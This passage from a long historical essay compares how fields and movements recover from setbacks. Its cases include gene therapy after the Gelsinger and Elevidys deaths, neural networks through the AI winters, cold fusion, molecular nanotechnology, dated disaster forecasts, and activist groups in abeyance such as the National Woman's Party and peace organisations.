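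In 2017, the FDA approved its first AAV therapy, Luxturna, for an inherited form of blindness. The evidence for it was better, and even someone who distrusted the whole field could understand the test used in its main trial. Patients walked an obstacle course in dim light, and treated patients improved far more than an untreated control group.

### The Elevidys deaths

The American company Sarepta sells Elevidys, an AAV therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease that mostly affects boys. The therapy costs $3.2 million per patient, and its benefits were in dispute before anyone died. Rees's *When the Regulator Becomes the Risk*, a critic's account, notes that the drug missed the main goal of its decisive trial, and that a senior FDA official overruled his reviewers in 2024 to extend its use to patients who could no longer walk.

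Two teenagers who couldn't walk died of liver failure after treatment with Sarepta's Elevidys, one in March 2025 and one in June. In July news emerged that a 51-year-old had died in a trial of another Sarepta therapy with the same vector. The FDA put the company's trials with that vector on hold and asked it to stop all shipments of Elevidys. About ten days later, the agency allowed shipments to resume for patients who could walk. In November it added its strongest warning to the label and limited approval to patients aged four or older who can walk.

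| | Gelsinger, 1999 | French leukaemias, 2002–03 | Elevidys, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from first known harm to broad halt | 4 months | 5 months | 4 months |
| What American regulators stopped | All human trials at one institute | All trials with one type of vector in blood stem cells | One product, and trials with the same vector |
| How soon they eased the halt | Wilson ran no human trials for years | About 3 months | About 10 days for patients who can walk |
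| Evidence of benefit at the time | None | Strong | Disputed |
| Did regulators allege misconduct? | Yes | No | No |

The 2025 response was therefore narrower than the one in 1999. Regulators settled the main questions sooner, but they acted no faster after the first harm. *Balancing Safety Access in Rare Disease*, an opinion article in BioSpace, argued that even the brief halt was too broad because it also stopped treatment for patients who could walk, among whom Sarepta had reported no new danger.

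Sarepta suffered most of the damage. It laid off about 500 people and shifted away from gene therapy towards drugs that silence genes. Its share price fell 80% during 2025, according to BioSpace's *Sarepta Saga Has 'Gone on Too Long' as Competitors Catch Up* (2026). Sarepta Therapeutics (2026) reported Elevidys sales of $102 million in the first quarter of 2026, and the company replaced its chief executive in July. It is testing whether a drug that suppresses the immune system can protect the livers of patients who can't walk.

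Other companies carried on. Regenxbio still planned to apply for approval of a rival Duchenne therapy, and the headlines in BioPharma Dive's *Trendline on Gene Therapy* include FDA approval of a gene therapy for hearing loss and new rules for testing personalised treatments. It's too early to tell from trial counts whether researchers have quietly avoided high-dose AAV. The response was probably narrower partly because gene therapy now had several approved products from different companies, so people no longer judged the whole field by one bad product.

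### Whether reform or technology did more

Gene therapy's recovery involved an account of what had gone wrong, rules that outsiders could accept, a changed method and a success that critics could check. The account was never complete. Scientists explained the immune reaction and inspectors described the failures of conduct, but Paul Gelsinger was still asking Penn and the FDA to release their records ten years after his son's death. A field can apparently recover without a full public account if outsiders learn enough to see what has to change.

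The new rules came fairly early. By the 2005 settlement, Penn had made training mandatory for researchers and called its system a national model. Arthur Caplan, who chaired the university's bioethics department, said in The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Penn settles gene therapy lawsuit* (2005) that people had already strengthened oversight. The Gelsingers had sued both Penn and Caplan, so neither was a neutral judge. But the number of trials stayed at about 100 a year until 2012, when it should have started to climb in the mid-2000s if the field had lacked only better rules.

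Better technology is a more plausible explanation for the later growth. Trials for single-gene diseases, the kind Gelsinger had joined, averaged about nine a year up to 2015 and about 39 a year from then until early 2023. But cancer trials accounted for most of the growth in total trials, and much of that growth came from engineered immune cells, a different technology from the AAV vectors that replaced adenovirus in the liver. Total growth therefore overstates how far the original programme recovered.

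The Penn trial shows that good conduct and good technology can't substitute for each other. Its vector reached only about 1% of liver cells, even though the mouse experiments had looked promising. If the team had reported every warning sign and obtained proper consent, Gelsinger might well have lived, but patients would still have had no treatment. A team that had a better vector but hid its side effects could have caused another scandal. The reforms probably helped keep trials going during the plateau, while the new vectors did more to make the field grow again.

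In 2016 researchers asked an NIH advisory committee to consider the first new gene therapy trial for OTC deficiency. *Nature editorial* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2016) recounts that Gelsinger's death was on the agenda. The researchers argued that the technology and the understanding of the body's response had advanced enough to try again. They planned to use AAV8, one of the vectors from Wilson's laboratory. By 2021 many of the 11 participants had benefited and none had suffered a serious safety problem, according to a news report carried by the Center for Genetics and Society.

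## Fields discredited by promises they did not keep

A field can lose its reputation without a death or a fraud if its researchers promise more than they deliver. Large claims attract money at first, especially from funders who can't judge the work themselves. If the results fall short, the critics who doubted the claims gain authority, and a funder who wants to leave can cite those critics. After the money has gone, the field's name on an application counts against it because reviewers remember the failure. Students choose other topics, and some of the researchers who stay stop using the name.

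Artificial intelligence (AI) has lost credibility over unkept promises more than once, in periods researchers call "AI winters". Neural networks, now its main method, fell out of favour twice and recovered both times.

### The perceptron and the book that buried it

A neural network consists of many simple connected units. Its builders show it examples and adjust the strengths of its connections (the weights) until it gives the right answers, rather than programming it with rules. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, developed an early version called the perceptron in the late 1950s with money from the US Navy. In July 1958 The New York Times reported that the Navy expected such machines eventually to walk, talk, see, reproduce themselves and be conscious.

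The rival approach, symbolic AI, wrote explicit rules for manipulating symbols. In 1969 two of its leaders, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what the simplest networks can't do. The best-known example is "exclusive or", which should give 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. A single unit with weights w₁ and w₂ gives 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ exceeds a threshold θ. It would therefore have to satisfy

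0 ≤ θ, w₁ > θ, w₂ > θ, and w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ

The middle two conditions imply that w₁ + w₂ is greater than 2θ, which is at least θ because θ isn't negative. That contradicts the last condition, so no weights work. An extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem, but in 1969 nobody had a reliable way to train a network with hidden units like this.

Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, interviewed many of the people involved and found that the field's decline began before *Perceptrons*, the book by Minsky and Papert that is usually blamed for it. A review article had already used the exclusive-or function to explain the limits of simple networks in 1961. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford spent years trying to train networks with several layers, failed, and moved to other work around 1965. Another group, at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI),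 gave up at about the same time. It hired a former student of Minsky's to teach it the programming language of symbolic AI and began to build a robot called Shakey.

Rosenblatt continued his work with little money. A Navy official told Olazaran that the Office of Naval Research could offer grants of $40,000 or $50,000, while the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, could give hundreds of thousands or even millions. ARPA backed symbolic AI, and by one estimate it supplied about 75% of American AI funding between 1964 and 1974. The same official said Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger grants well before the book came out. Growth in federal science funding also slowed from about 1965, and a rule in the Pentagon's 1970 budget required research to have direct military relevance. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971. Smithsonian Magazine reports that a visitor later that decade saw one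 of his laboratory's machines gathering dust in a barn.

Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* still did some damage. *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) argues that people came to read the book's proofs as evidence against all neural networks because symbolic AI was establishing itself as the legitimate approach. The proofs covered only simple perceptrons. Minsky and Papert offered an "intuitive judgement" that networks with more layers were unlikely to do better. Minsky said in 1981 that the book had put a stop to a literature of several thousand papers. Papert's *One AI or Many?*, written after the field had revived, likened the standard account, including his own part in it, to a fairy tale.

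Olazaran's interviewees were recalling events from more than 20 years earlier, and some had reasons to play down their own failures. He also belongs to a school of sociology that refuses to explain the outcome of a scientific dispute by the winners' technical superiority. Yet his own interviews contain a technical explanation, since both Stanford groups left the field after failing to train networks with several layers. *Perceptrons* can't have driven them out, because they had already left. It more likely kept new people from joining during the 1970s, though nobody can say how many would have joined.

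### Work that continued under other names

Some of the work survived because it had other uses. In 1959 Widrow and his student Marcian Hoff devised a rule for adjusting weights. It never produced a thinking machine, but it worked very well in antennas that ignore jamming signals, in modems and in devices that remove echoes from long-distance calls. In 1986 Widrow won a prize for contributions to telecommunications. A count of neural network papers from those years would have missed one of the field's most widely used results.

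Other researchers moved towards studying the brain. Olazaran lists about a dozen who continued through the 1970s, among them Teuvo Kohonen in Finland, Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan, Stephen Grossberg in the United States and Geoffrey Hinton in Britain. Much of their work was on memory or how nerve connections form, so psychologists and neuroscientists could judge it without taking a position on AI. Relatively more of this work continued in Europe than in the United States, where symbolic AI was more dominant.

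In 1979 Hinton and James Anderson brought some of these scattered people together at a small meeting in La Jolla, California. Two years later a group called "parallel distributed processing" formed at the nearby university. It included psychologists such as David Rumelhart, who had worked in the symbolic tradition and become frustrated with it. Its money came partly from a private funder, the System Development Foundation, and partly from the Office of Naval Research, which had also supported Rosenblatt.

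### Symbolic AI breaks its own promises

Researchers in symbolic AI also made large claims. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within 20 years. In 1973 the applied mathematician James Lighthill reviewed the field for Britain's Science Research Council and concluded that no part of it had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. His main technical objection was that the number of possibilities a program must search grows explosively. With ten choices at each step, a five-step problem has 100,000 possible paths and a 20-step problem has 10²⁰, so success on toy problems is little evidence that a program can solve real ones.

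Britain cut its AI funding, mainly for robotics, and American cuts to robotics followed. The American cuts affected SRI's Shakey robot project, so the researchers there who had left neural networks for a more promising approach lost support a second time.

British AI recovered because of competition from Japan, not because it had answered Lighthill's criticisms. In October 1981 Japan launched a ten-year, $850 million computing project with AI at its centre, and Western governments feared that they would fall behind. Britain responded with the Alvey programme, worth about £350 million over five years, of which the government paid roughly £200 million. The programme supported AI under the name "intelligent knowledge-based systems", reportedly in part because Lighthill's report had given the old name a bad reputation.

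The money went largely into expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as rules. The industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, according to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook. But rules were expensive to write and update, and the programs failed on cases their authors hadn't foreseen. The market for the specialised computers that ran many of them collapsed in 1987, when cheaper general-purpose machines caught up. DARPA also reduced its support, and Japan's project ended in 1992 without reaching its main goals.

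Attendance at AI conferences, a rough measure of the field's recovery, returned to its boom-time level only in the early 2010s, about 25 years later, according to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. By then the field's work had become more specialised, and the people who had once met at two general AI conferences attended about a dozen on topics such as robots and computer vision. Rodney Brooks, who took over MIT's AI laboratory in 1997, complained that researchers had retreated into subproblems and no longer talked about reproducing the whole of human intelligence. The New York Times reported in 2005 that some computer scientists had avoided the term "artificial intelligence" for fear of looking like dreamers.

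### Neural networks return twice

Neural networks made their first return while expert systems were still selling. In 1986 Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that a method called backpropagation could train hidden units. It replaces the abrupt threshold with a smooth curve, so that a small change in any weight changes the network's error E slightly. It then works backwards from the output to calculate each weight's effect on the error, and changes the weight by

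Δw = −η ∂E/∂w

where η sets the size of the step. Others had found the method earlier, but this time people had computers fast enough to try it. One early network, NETtalk, learned to convert English text to speech sounds. It reached 95% accuracy on the text used to train it and 78% on new text from the same speaker.

Attendance at American neural network meetings grew from 60 in 1985 to about 1,500 at the largest meeting in 1987 and 2,200 in 1988. Michel Rappa and Koenraad Debackere of MIT, cited by Olazaran, estimated that the research community grew from 200 people to 1,200 between 1986 and 1988. In their later survey of 700 researchers, three-quarters had entered the field since 1984. About a third came from electrical engineering and a fifth from physical science, but only 5% from psychology and cognitive science. Newcomers from outside the field therefore did much of the rebuilding,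 as they did in medical subfields that had lost a star scientist.

Large claims returned as well. In 1988, a DARPA manager called the technology "more important than the atom bomb", and a study for the agency proposed spending $390 million on it over eight years. DARPA approved $33 million over 28 months. Its caution is understandable, since by one account it had spent $500 million on AI over the previous ten years.

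Neural networks fell out of favour a second time in the mid-1990s. Networks with many layers were still hard to train, because the error signal often faded as it passed back through them. Rival methods such as support vector machines did as well on many tasks and had clearer mathematics behind them. In 2000, the organisers of the field's main conference pointed out that submissions with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted, as the Microsoft researchers Patrice Simard, Dave Steinkraus and John Platt recalled in 2003. Companies still used neural networks. By the late 1990s, networks that Yann LeCun and his colleagues had built at Bell Labs were reading more than a tenth of the cheques written in the United States.

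In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) started a programme called "Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception" under Hinton, who had moved to Toronto. LeCun and Yoshua Bengio joined it. CIFAR spent only a few hundred thousand dollars a year on the programme, much of it on bringing researchers together, but few other funders wanted the work. In 2006 Hinton and two colleagues published a way to train deep networks one layer at a time, and "deep learning" gradually became the new name for neural network research.

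The breakthrough came in 2012, in a public contest to identify objects in photographs. Hinton and two students entered a neural network whose five best guesses left out the correct label for 15.3% of the images, compared with 26.2% for the best rival. The organisers scored every entry on the same images, so nobody had to rely on Hinton's own account of the result, and most competitors soon switched to neural networks.

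CIFAR can't take all the credit. The winning network depended on graphics chips made for video games and a collection of 1.2 million labelled images, neither of which CIFAR created, and it didn't use the 2006 training method. CIFAR's contribution was to keep a small group of experts in contact until the chips and the data arrived. That was probably worth far more than it cost, but CIFAR couldn't have known in 2004 that the wait would be eight years rather than 30.

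### Cold fusion

On 23 March 1989 two chemists, Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, told a press conference at the University of Utah that they had achieved nuclear fusion in a jar. They had passed a current through heavy water (water containing deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen) using a palladium electrode, and said this produced more heat than any chemical reaction could explain. Utah's legislature soon committed $5 million to the research.

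Physicists quickly objected that ordinary deuterium fusion producing one watt of heat also releases almost a trillion neutrons a second, enough to endanger anyone nearby, and nobody had detected anything close to that. Several major laboratories tried the experiment and found no extra heat. Some others reported heat but couldn't produce it reliably. In November 1989 a panel for the US Department of Energy found no convincing evidence of a new nuclear process and advised against a special programme, but left room for modest grants. Utah's cold fusion institute closed in 1991.

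Cold fusion research continued after most scientists had declared the subject dead. A Toyota-backed laboratory in France employed Pons and Fleischmann for several years, and Japan's government ran its own programme. In *Undead Science* (2002), the sociologist Bart Simon describes how the remaining researchers went on experimenting, held their own conferences and wrote largely for one another. He explains how a rejected field persists without judging whether its researchers were right. They began to call their subject "low-energy nuclear reactions". A second Department of Energy review, in 2004, reached much the same conclusions as the first.

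Later funders were willing to test cold fusion again. Google spent about $10 million from 2015 on a team of some 30 researchers, who reported in Nature in 2019 that they had found no evidence of it. They said they had not ruled out every claim, because some require extreme concentrations of deuterium in palladium that are very hard to reach. In 2023 ARPA-E, the Department of Energy's agency for high-risk research, awarded $10 million to eight projects intended to settle the question.

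One of the groups from Google's project, at the University of British Columbia, published a more modest result in 2025. The group fired deuterium at a palladium target and found that loading the target with extra deuterium by electrolysis raised the rate of fusion by about 15%. The device used vastly more energy than it released. The group counted neutrons, which other physicists accept as a sign of fusion, rather than relying on heat. Work like this may make part of cold fusion research respectable again, but the finding does not support the 1989 claims.

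### Nanotechnology without its founder

K. Eric Drexler popularised the word "nanotechnology" in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He used it to describe building with tiny machines, called assemblers, that could make almost any stable structure by placing atoms precisely. He also warned that self-copying machines might spread out of control.

*Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser 2017) identifies several habits that may have stunted the field. Its advocates wrote for a wide public before they had done much technical work. They were also dismissive of chemistry, the discipline most likely to supply them with recruits and grants. Chemists resented the attention the idea received, and some wrongly believed it had also brought in a lot of money.

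President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, and President Bush signed a law in December 2003 that authorised $3.7 billion over four years. (Muehlhauser dates the programme to Bush's law.) Most of the money went to chemistry and materials science at very small scales. Two days before Bush signed the law, a chemistry magazine printed an exchange in which Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, told Drexler that assemblers were impossible and accused him of frightening children. An earlier draft of the law had called for a study of Drexler's kind of manufacturing, but the final text replaced it with a study of molecules that assemble themselves, a topic chemists already accepted.

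The programme's leaders had reasons to keep Drexler out, since they were asking Congress for billions and the public associated him with runaway machines. His supporters had helped make the word "nanotechnology" famous, and other people used it to raise money for different work. When a National Research Council committee examined his ideas in 2006, it concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what the systems he proposed might achieve, and recommended experiments. Drexler now uses the term "atomically precise manufacturing".

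Cryonicists, who freeze dead people in the hope of reviving them later, had a similar quarrel with cryobiologists. By one cryonicist's account, which Muehlhauser warns may be biased, the cryobiologists changed their society's bylaws to keep cryonicists out and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. Muehlhauser is very uncertain how much such hostility mattered in either field. Doubts about whether assemblers and revival are possible could by themselves explain the slow growth.

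### Why only one of the three recovered

| | Neural networks | Cold fusion | Molecular nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could outsiders reproduce a result? | Yes, from 1986 and more clearly from 2012 | Not the excess heat, at least not reliably | There was no assembler to test |
| Were established scientists alienated? | Symbolic AI researchers were hostile, but engineers, psychologists and physicists were open to it | Most physicists were | Many chemists were |
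| Could the work continue under another name? | Yes, in telecommunications and brain research | Only in part, because reviewers recognised the old claim | Related chemistry could, but without Drexler's aims |
| Standing today | AI's main method | Marginal, with occasional official tests | Marginal, while the programme that uses the name thrives |

The reproducible result probably mattered most. Gene therapy also grew again mainly after its technology improved. But this explanation is partly circular, since a field that never produces a repeatable result may be wrong, in which case tact and patience would not have saved it. We can't tell from three cases whether an idea was false or was true but badly presented.

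Hostility alone doesn't seem to end a field. Grossberg, who taught at MIT in the early 1970s, remembered Minsky and Papert's "political hostility" to his work, but neural network research still recovered. Its researchers could find jobs in other disciplines. Drexler's supporters had fewer such options because they had annoyed people in the discipline best placed to employ them.

Renaming helps if the useful part of the work doesn't depend on the discredited claim. Engineers could use Widrow's rule to cancel echoes without believing in electronic brains. A new name for cold fusion changed little because physicists had rejected the excess heat itself. Renaming also makes the older work harder for newcomers to find. When Widrow went to a neural network conference in 1986, nobody there knew him. A speaker mentioned that Widrow had done something similar in 1963, and Widrow had to raise his hand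 and introduce himself.

### Warnings that carry a date

A field that predicts danger by a certain date can lose credibility in the same way, and it will have more trouble regaining it. Neural network researchers missed their early promises but could still fulfill them decades later by building a machine that worked. A disaster that came later than predicted would also vindicate the people who warned of it, but their warning would have failed to prevent it.

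Suppose that a listener thinks it equally likely that a forecaster understands the subject or doesn't. Disasters that a knowledgeable forecaster predicts happen by the stated date 60% of the time, and those that an ignorant one predicts happen 10% of the time. If the date passes quietly, the listener's confidence in the forecaster should fall from 50% to

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.9) = 31%

After a second predicted date passes without the event, it falls to 16%. Careful forecasters give probabilities rather than deadlines, which should limit the damage, but journalists and opponents tend to remember the year. AI forecasts that name a year carry this risk.

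The usual reply is that a warning may fail because people heeded it. This can be sound. If precautions would have prevented 80% of such disasters, the predicted date was likely to pass without one whether or not the forecaster knew anything, and the listener's confidence in the forecaster should fall only to 47%. But a forecaster who was simply wrong can give the same reply.

The reply is convincing for the ozone layer. Scientists warned that certain industrial gases were destroying it, governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out, and scientists have since measured falling levels of the gases and the first signs of the layer's recovery. The reply is more contested for the millennium bug, the fear that old software would misread the year 2000. The US Commerce Department estimated that Americans spent about $100 billion on repairs. Little went wrong in the United States, but the same was true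 in countries that had spent far less. Defenders of the repairs answer that programmers had found real faults in testing, and that those countries relied less on old computers and benefited from other people's repairs.

The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Far fewer did, partly because of new high-yield crops. Farmers in India and Pakistan were already planting these crops when the book appeared, so the crops can't have been a response to it. This makes it a weak defense to say that Ehrlich's warning helped prevent the famine.

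A field's forecasters can make the reply more credible by preparing it in advance. They can state which precautions would change the prediction and what measurable effects those precautions should have if they work. They can also publish smaller, shorter-term predictions that scientists outside the field can check. Those scientists have to be willing to check them, which is less likely if the field's supporters have insulted them, as Drexler's supporters did. Changing the name would protect AI risk work less than it protected neural network research. Technical work on AI risk could continue as research on software reliability or security, but people campaigning for precautions have to say what the danger is.

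## How groups last through years of low support

Campaigners who can't rename their cause must keep it going until the public or the government will listen again, which can take decades. According to Crossley (2022), a movement in this state, called abeyance, still challenges the authorities and links one period of mass activity to the next.

*Abeyance structure* (Johsua, 2009) traces its title term to Ephraim Mizruchi, who wrote in 1983 about how societies keep marginal and dissident people occupied to preserve the social order. In 1989 the sociologist Verta Taylor asked instead how protest movements survive. She objected to "immaculate conception" accounts of the 1960s, in which new movements seem to come from nowhere.

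### The National Woman's Party

Taylor studied the American women's rights movement from 1945 to the 1960s, using archives and interviews with women who had been active in it. Her main case was the National Woman's Party, whose forerunner Alice Paul founded in 1913 to win the vote. Police arrested party members for picketing the White House in 1917 and 1918. After women won the vote in 1920, the party campaigned for the Equal Rights Amendment, which would ban legal discrimination by sex. The Library of Congress' *Records of the National Woman's Party* notes that supporters reintroduced the amendment in every session of Congress for 49 years.

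The party had 60,000 members in the last years of the suffrage campaign, about 4,000 in 1945 and 1,400 in 1952. Its active members fell from 627 in 1947 to 200 in 1952, a loss of about 20% a year. The press mocked feminists, and a popular 1947 book called them severe neurotics. By then only the party still called itself "feminist".

A hostile climate doesn't affect every organisation equally. *The pitfalls of winning*, a comparison of the party with the main suffrage association between 1910 and 1930, published in 2010, found that an organisation's response depended on its internal dynamics, and that single-issue organisations responded more quickly. Taylor identified five internal properties that help a group survive:

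- **Temporality** is the length of time members stay. A few people who remain for decades keep an organisation more stable than many who come and go. Some of the party's active members had joined before 1920, so they already knew the work and one another.
- **Commitment** is attachment to the group's beliefs, goals and tactics. It kept members from moving to other causes when they had little prospect of success and few rewards for staying.
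- **Exclusiveness** means limiting membership to a small, like-minded core. The party's leaders preferred an elite vanguard to a mass membership, which left them with fewer disagreements to settle.
- **Centralisation** puts decisions in a few hands. It gave the party stability, coordination and technical expertise, so that a handful of people could keep lobbying Congress.
- **Culture** gives marginal people a reason to carry on. The party's headquarters in Washington, Belmont House, was also a home for some members and a place where nobody thought feminism was an illness.

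These properties caused conflict within the party. In 1947 and again in 1953, members rebelled against Paul's control and her refusal to let state branches recruit more widely, and the party lost members both times. A letter circulated in 1947 accused her of treating her own circle as an elite and everyone else as common folk.

Its members were also ageing. Paul was 60 in 1945 and 81 when a mass women's movement began to form in 1966. In *Survival in the Doldrums*, Rupp and Taylor (1987) describe a small, isolated and socially uniform movement, distant from black, labour and socialist organisations and often very conservative. They conclude that this uniformity left it no chance of mounting a broad challenge.

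### What the party left to the next movement

Taylor credits party members with a crucial part in President Kennedy's 1961 decision to set up a Commission on the Status of Women, and in the addition of sex to the ban on employment discrimination in Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

Both helped produce the National Organization for Women (NOW). States copied Kennedy's commission, and delegates from the state commissions met in Washington in June 1966. Some of them, angry that the government wasn't enforcing the ban on sex discrimination, started NOW. Four of the ten people who signed its original statement of purpose belonged to the National Woman's Party. Members of the new movement later held celebrations at Belmont House and lobbied for the Equal Rights Amendment from there.

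The party's share of the credit for the commission is open to dispute. Esther Peterson, the official who did most to create it, opposed the amendment, and in 1963 the commission reported that the country did not yet need such an amendment. The party has a stronger claim to credit for Title VII, because its members had pressed for the wording and the congressman who introduced it had long supported their amendment. But the younger, more radical branch of the 1960s movement came largely out of civil rights and student politics and owed the party much less.

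NOW also adopted the party's main goal, the Equal Rights Amendment. The United Auto Workers' Women's Committee had been lending NOW its office in Detroit. Freeman recounts that NOW lost the office in 1967 because the union disliked its support for the amendment, and then had to spend scarce money on rent in Washington. Congress passed the amendment in 1972, but too few states ratified it before the deadline.

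The National Woman's Party never became large again. It stopped lobbying in 1997, according to the National Park Service's *Belmont-Paul Women's Equality*, and ceased to operate independently in 2020, according to the Alice Paul Institute's *National Woman's Party*. NOW began with 28 women and had 300 members within a few months and 3,000 by the end of the decade, according to Oxford University Press' *An idea whose time had come*. History News Network lists nuns and radical labour leaders, Democrats and Republicans, and black, Latina and white women among its founders. Oxford University Press calls the ambiguity of their founding plan NOW's greatest strength, since later feminists could use it for their own purposes.

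### Activists who wait inside other organisations

Johsua points out that Taylor's definition is ambiguous about whether the structure that keeps a movement alive is the dormant organisation itself or other organisations that take in its members. The French Revolutionary Communist League relied on both. It grew quickly during the protests of May 1968 and lost much of its membership in the 1980s. Those who stayed kept its premises and printing press, but many were also active in trade unions and in associations for homeless and unemployed people. When protest revived in the 1990s, they had contacts and recent experience that a closed circle of revolutionaries would have lacked.

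Under a dictatorship, such hosts may be the only option. *Social movements in abeyance in non-democracies*, a 2015 case study of the women's movement in Franco's Spain, drew on published documents and 17 interviews. It found that some dictatorships force existing movements into abeyance and determine where activists organise, what they ask for and how they act. Neural-network researchers also used hosts, working in telecommunications and brain research during their decades of low support.

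### American peace groups as the Cold War ended

The National Woman's Party is a single case, and Taylor could study it only because it survived. *American Peace Movement Organizations* (Colwell and Bond, 1994) describes two surveys of American peace groups, drawn from a list made before most of the losses. In 1988 researchers sent questionnaires to a sample of groups from a 1987 directory, and more than 400 replied. They wrote to the same groups again in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

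Almost 250 groups replied the second time. The two-fifths that didn't reply include some that had closed and some that were still active, so probably no more than about 40% closed over the four years, or 12% a year. The surviving groups had also changed.

| Median group | 1988 | 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Members, larger groups | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| Annual spending, larger groups | $85,000 | $110,700 |
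| Members, smaller groups | 63 | 45 |
| Annual spending, smaller groups | $6,250 | $2,800 |

After inflation, median spending fell by about 62% among the smaller groups but rose by about 10% among the larger ones. Colwell and Bond read the medians as evidence of a major decline, which fits three of the four rows. The median in the other row may have risen because poorer groups closed. If three groups spend $40,000, $85,000 and $130,000 and the poorest closes, the median rises from $85,000 to $107,500 even if the other two spend the same as before.

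Bob Edwards and Sam Marullo, who worked on the surveys, examined in 1995 which groups had died. Kim (2012), in *Resource Mobilization and Organizational Mortality in the North Carolina Environmental Movement, 2003-2009*, reports that they found moderately professionalised small local groups more likely to die than those run entirely by volunteers. Edwards and Marullo had expected paid staff to protect a group.

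Fixed costs are one likely reason why mid-sized groups are more vulnerable to a loss of income than small or large ones. A volunteer group that spends $3,000 a year can lose half its income and continue by meeting in somebody's kitchen. A group that spends $30,000, including $20,000 on a part-time organiser, can't pay that salary if its income halves. It then loses the person who knows the members and keeps the accounts. A national organisation with ten employees can dismiss some of them and continue.

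The volunteers may also have stopped doing the work. Kleidman (1994), in *Volunteer Activism and Professionalism in Social Movement Organizations*, compared the umbrella organisations of three major peace campaigns and found that professionals can discourage volunteers, do their work for them or help them do more of it. When the money for an organiser's salary runs out, a group is worse off if the organiser has been doing the volunteers' work than if the organiser has been training them.

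The finding doesn't extend to every movement. Kim cites studies of poor people's organisations and of women's and racial-ethnic organisations in which the link between paid staff and survival was not significant. Rupp and Taylor found that women's organisations with professional staff held up well in years of low support. In Kim's own study of environmental groups in North Carolina, the traits that predicted a group's death differed greatly between volunteer groups and groups with staff.

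Older peace groups were probably more likely to survive. Researchers often find that new organisations fail at higher rates than old ones, because old ones have reliable routines and are known to outsiders. Many of the peace groups were less than seven years old in 1988, having formed during the boom of the early 1980s. Colwell and Bond expected many of the young groups to disappear and the older ones to maintain an infrastructure for the next surge.

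The surviving groups also changed their aims, which shows that a group can outlast the cause people joined it for. In 1988, both larger and smaller groups ranked the worldwide elimination of nuclear weapons among their three most important goals. By 1992, it had dropped out of the top three in both samples, and groups gave more weight to the environment. *Frame Changes and Social Movement Contraction*, an analysis of the same two surveys, also found a shift away from bilateral themes such as nuclear weapons.

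### Dutch activists after the missiles

Organisations can close while their members stay active elsewhere. In 1983 about 550,000 people demonstrated in The Hague against plans to station American cruise missiles in the Netherlands. More than 3.5 million signed a petition against the missiles in 1985, but the government approved them anyway. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to abolish missiles of this type, so none were stationed in the Netherlands and the movement lost its immediate target.

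Bert Klandermans followed Dutch peace activists through the decline and in 1994 distinguished three groups, summarised in *Disengaging from political activism* (Simiti, 2024). "Persisters" stayed in the peace movement, "shifters" moved to other movements or causes, and "terminators" gave up activism. A membership list does not separate shifters from terminators, but a shifter still knows how to run a meeting and may come back if the old issue revives. Later research also describes people who stop for some years and then return, for example once their children are older.

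Simiti reports that members become more likely to leave when others do, especially when friends leave. The friendships that hold a small group together in quiet years can therefore speed up its collapse once a few central people go. A shifter who stays in touch probably does less of this harm than one who leaves after a quarrel.

### The movement against nuclear weapons

Campaigns against nuclear weapons have grown and shrunk several times since 1945. David Meyer, a sociologist of protest, writes that scientists led the first wave, which lasted only a few years, until fear of the Soviet Union outweighed fear of nuclear war. Later waves helped restrain testing, spending and some weapons systems.

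In the late 1950s, fallout from nuclear tests in the atmosphere alarmed parents and doctors. New groups formed, including SANE in the United States in 1957 and the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) in Britain in 1958. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing above ground, and the movement quickly declined. The treaty had dealt with the fallout but not the weapons, and the two superpowers went on to explode more devices underground than they had tested before the treaty. The Vietnam War soon drew away many activists, whom Klandermans would call shifters.

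The next wave came about 17 years later. In December 1979 NATO decided to put new missiles in Europe, and relations between the superpowers were getting worse. Such events can bring recruits to any group that is ready for them. In Britain, CND had survived from the previous wave, and its national membership grew from a few thousand in the late 1970s to around 100,000 by the mid-1980s. Americans built a new organisation around Randall Forsberg's 1980 call for both sides to freeze the production of nuclear weapons, which older pacifist bodies such as the American Friends Service Committee helped to circulate. Up to a million people marched in New York in June 1982.

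Support fell again after the missile treaty of December 1987 and the end of the Cold War. No later protest has come close to the size of the 1982 march. But some organisations from that wave lasted. International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, which American and Soviet doctors had founded in 1980, launched the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) in 2007. ICAN worked mainly with governments that had no nuclear weapons. In July 2017, 122 countries voted for a treaty that prohibits the weapons altogether, and ICAN won the Nobel Peace Prize that year.

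The treaty came into force in 2021, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined it. Protest turnout never recovered from its decline after 1987. The movement still gained a new international law by redirecting its efforts to work that needed diplomats and legal experts far more than crowds, which a small organisation could manage. It is much harder to say whether the treaty has made nuclear war less likely.

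### Psychedelic research after 1970

Research on psychedelic drugs survived about three decades with very few human studies, even though a research field needs permits, laboratories and volunteers and can't just operate from a members' house.

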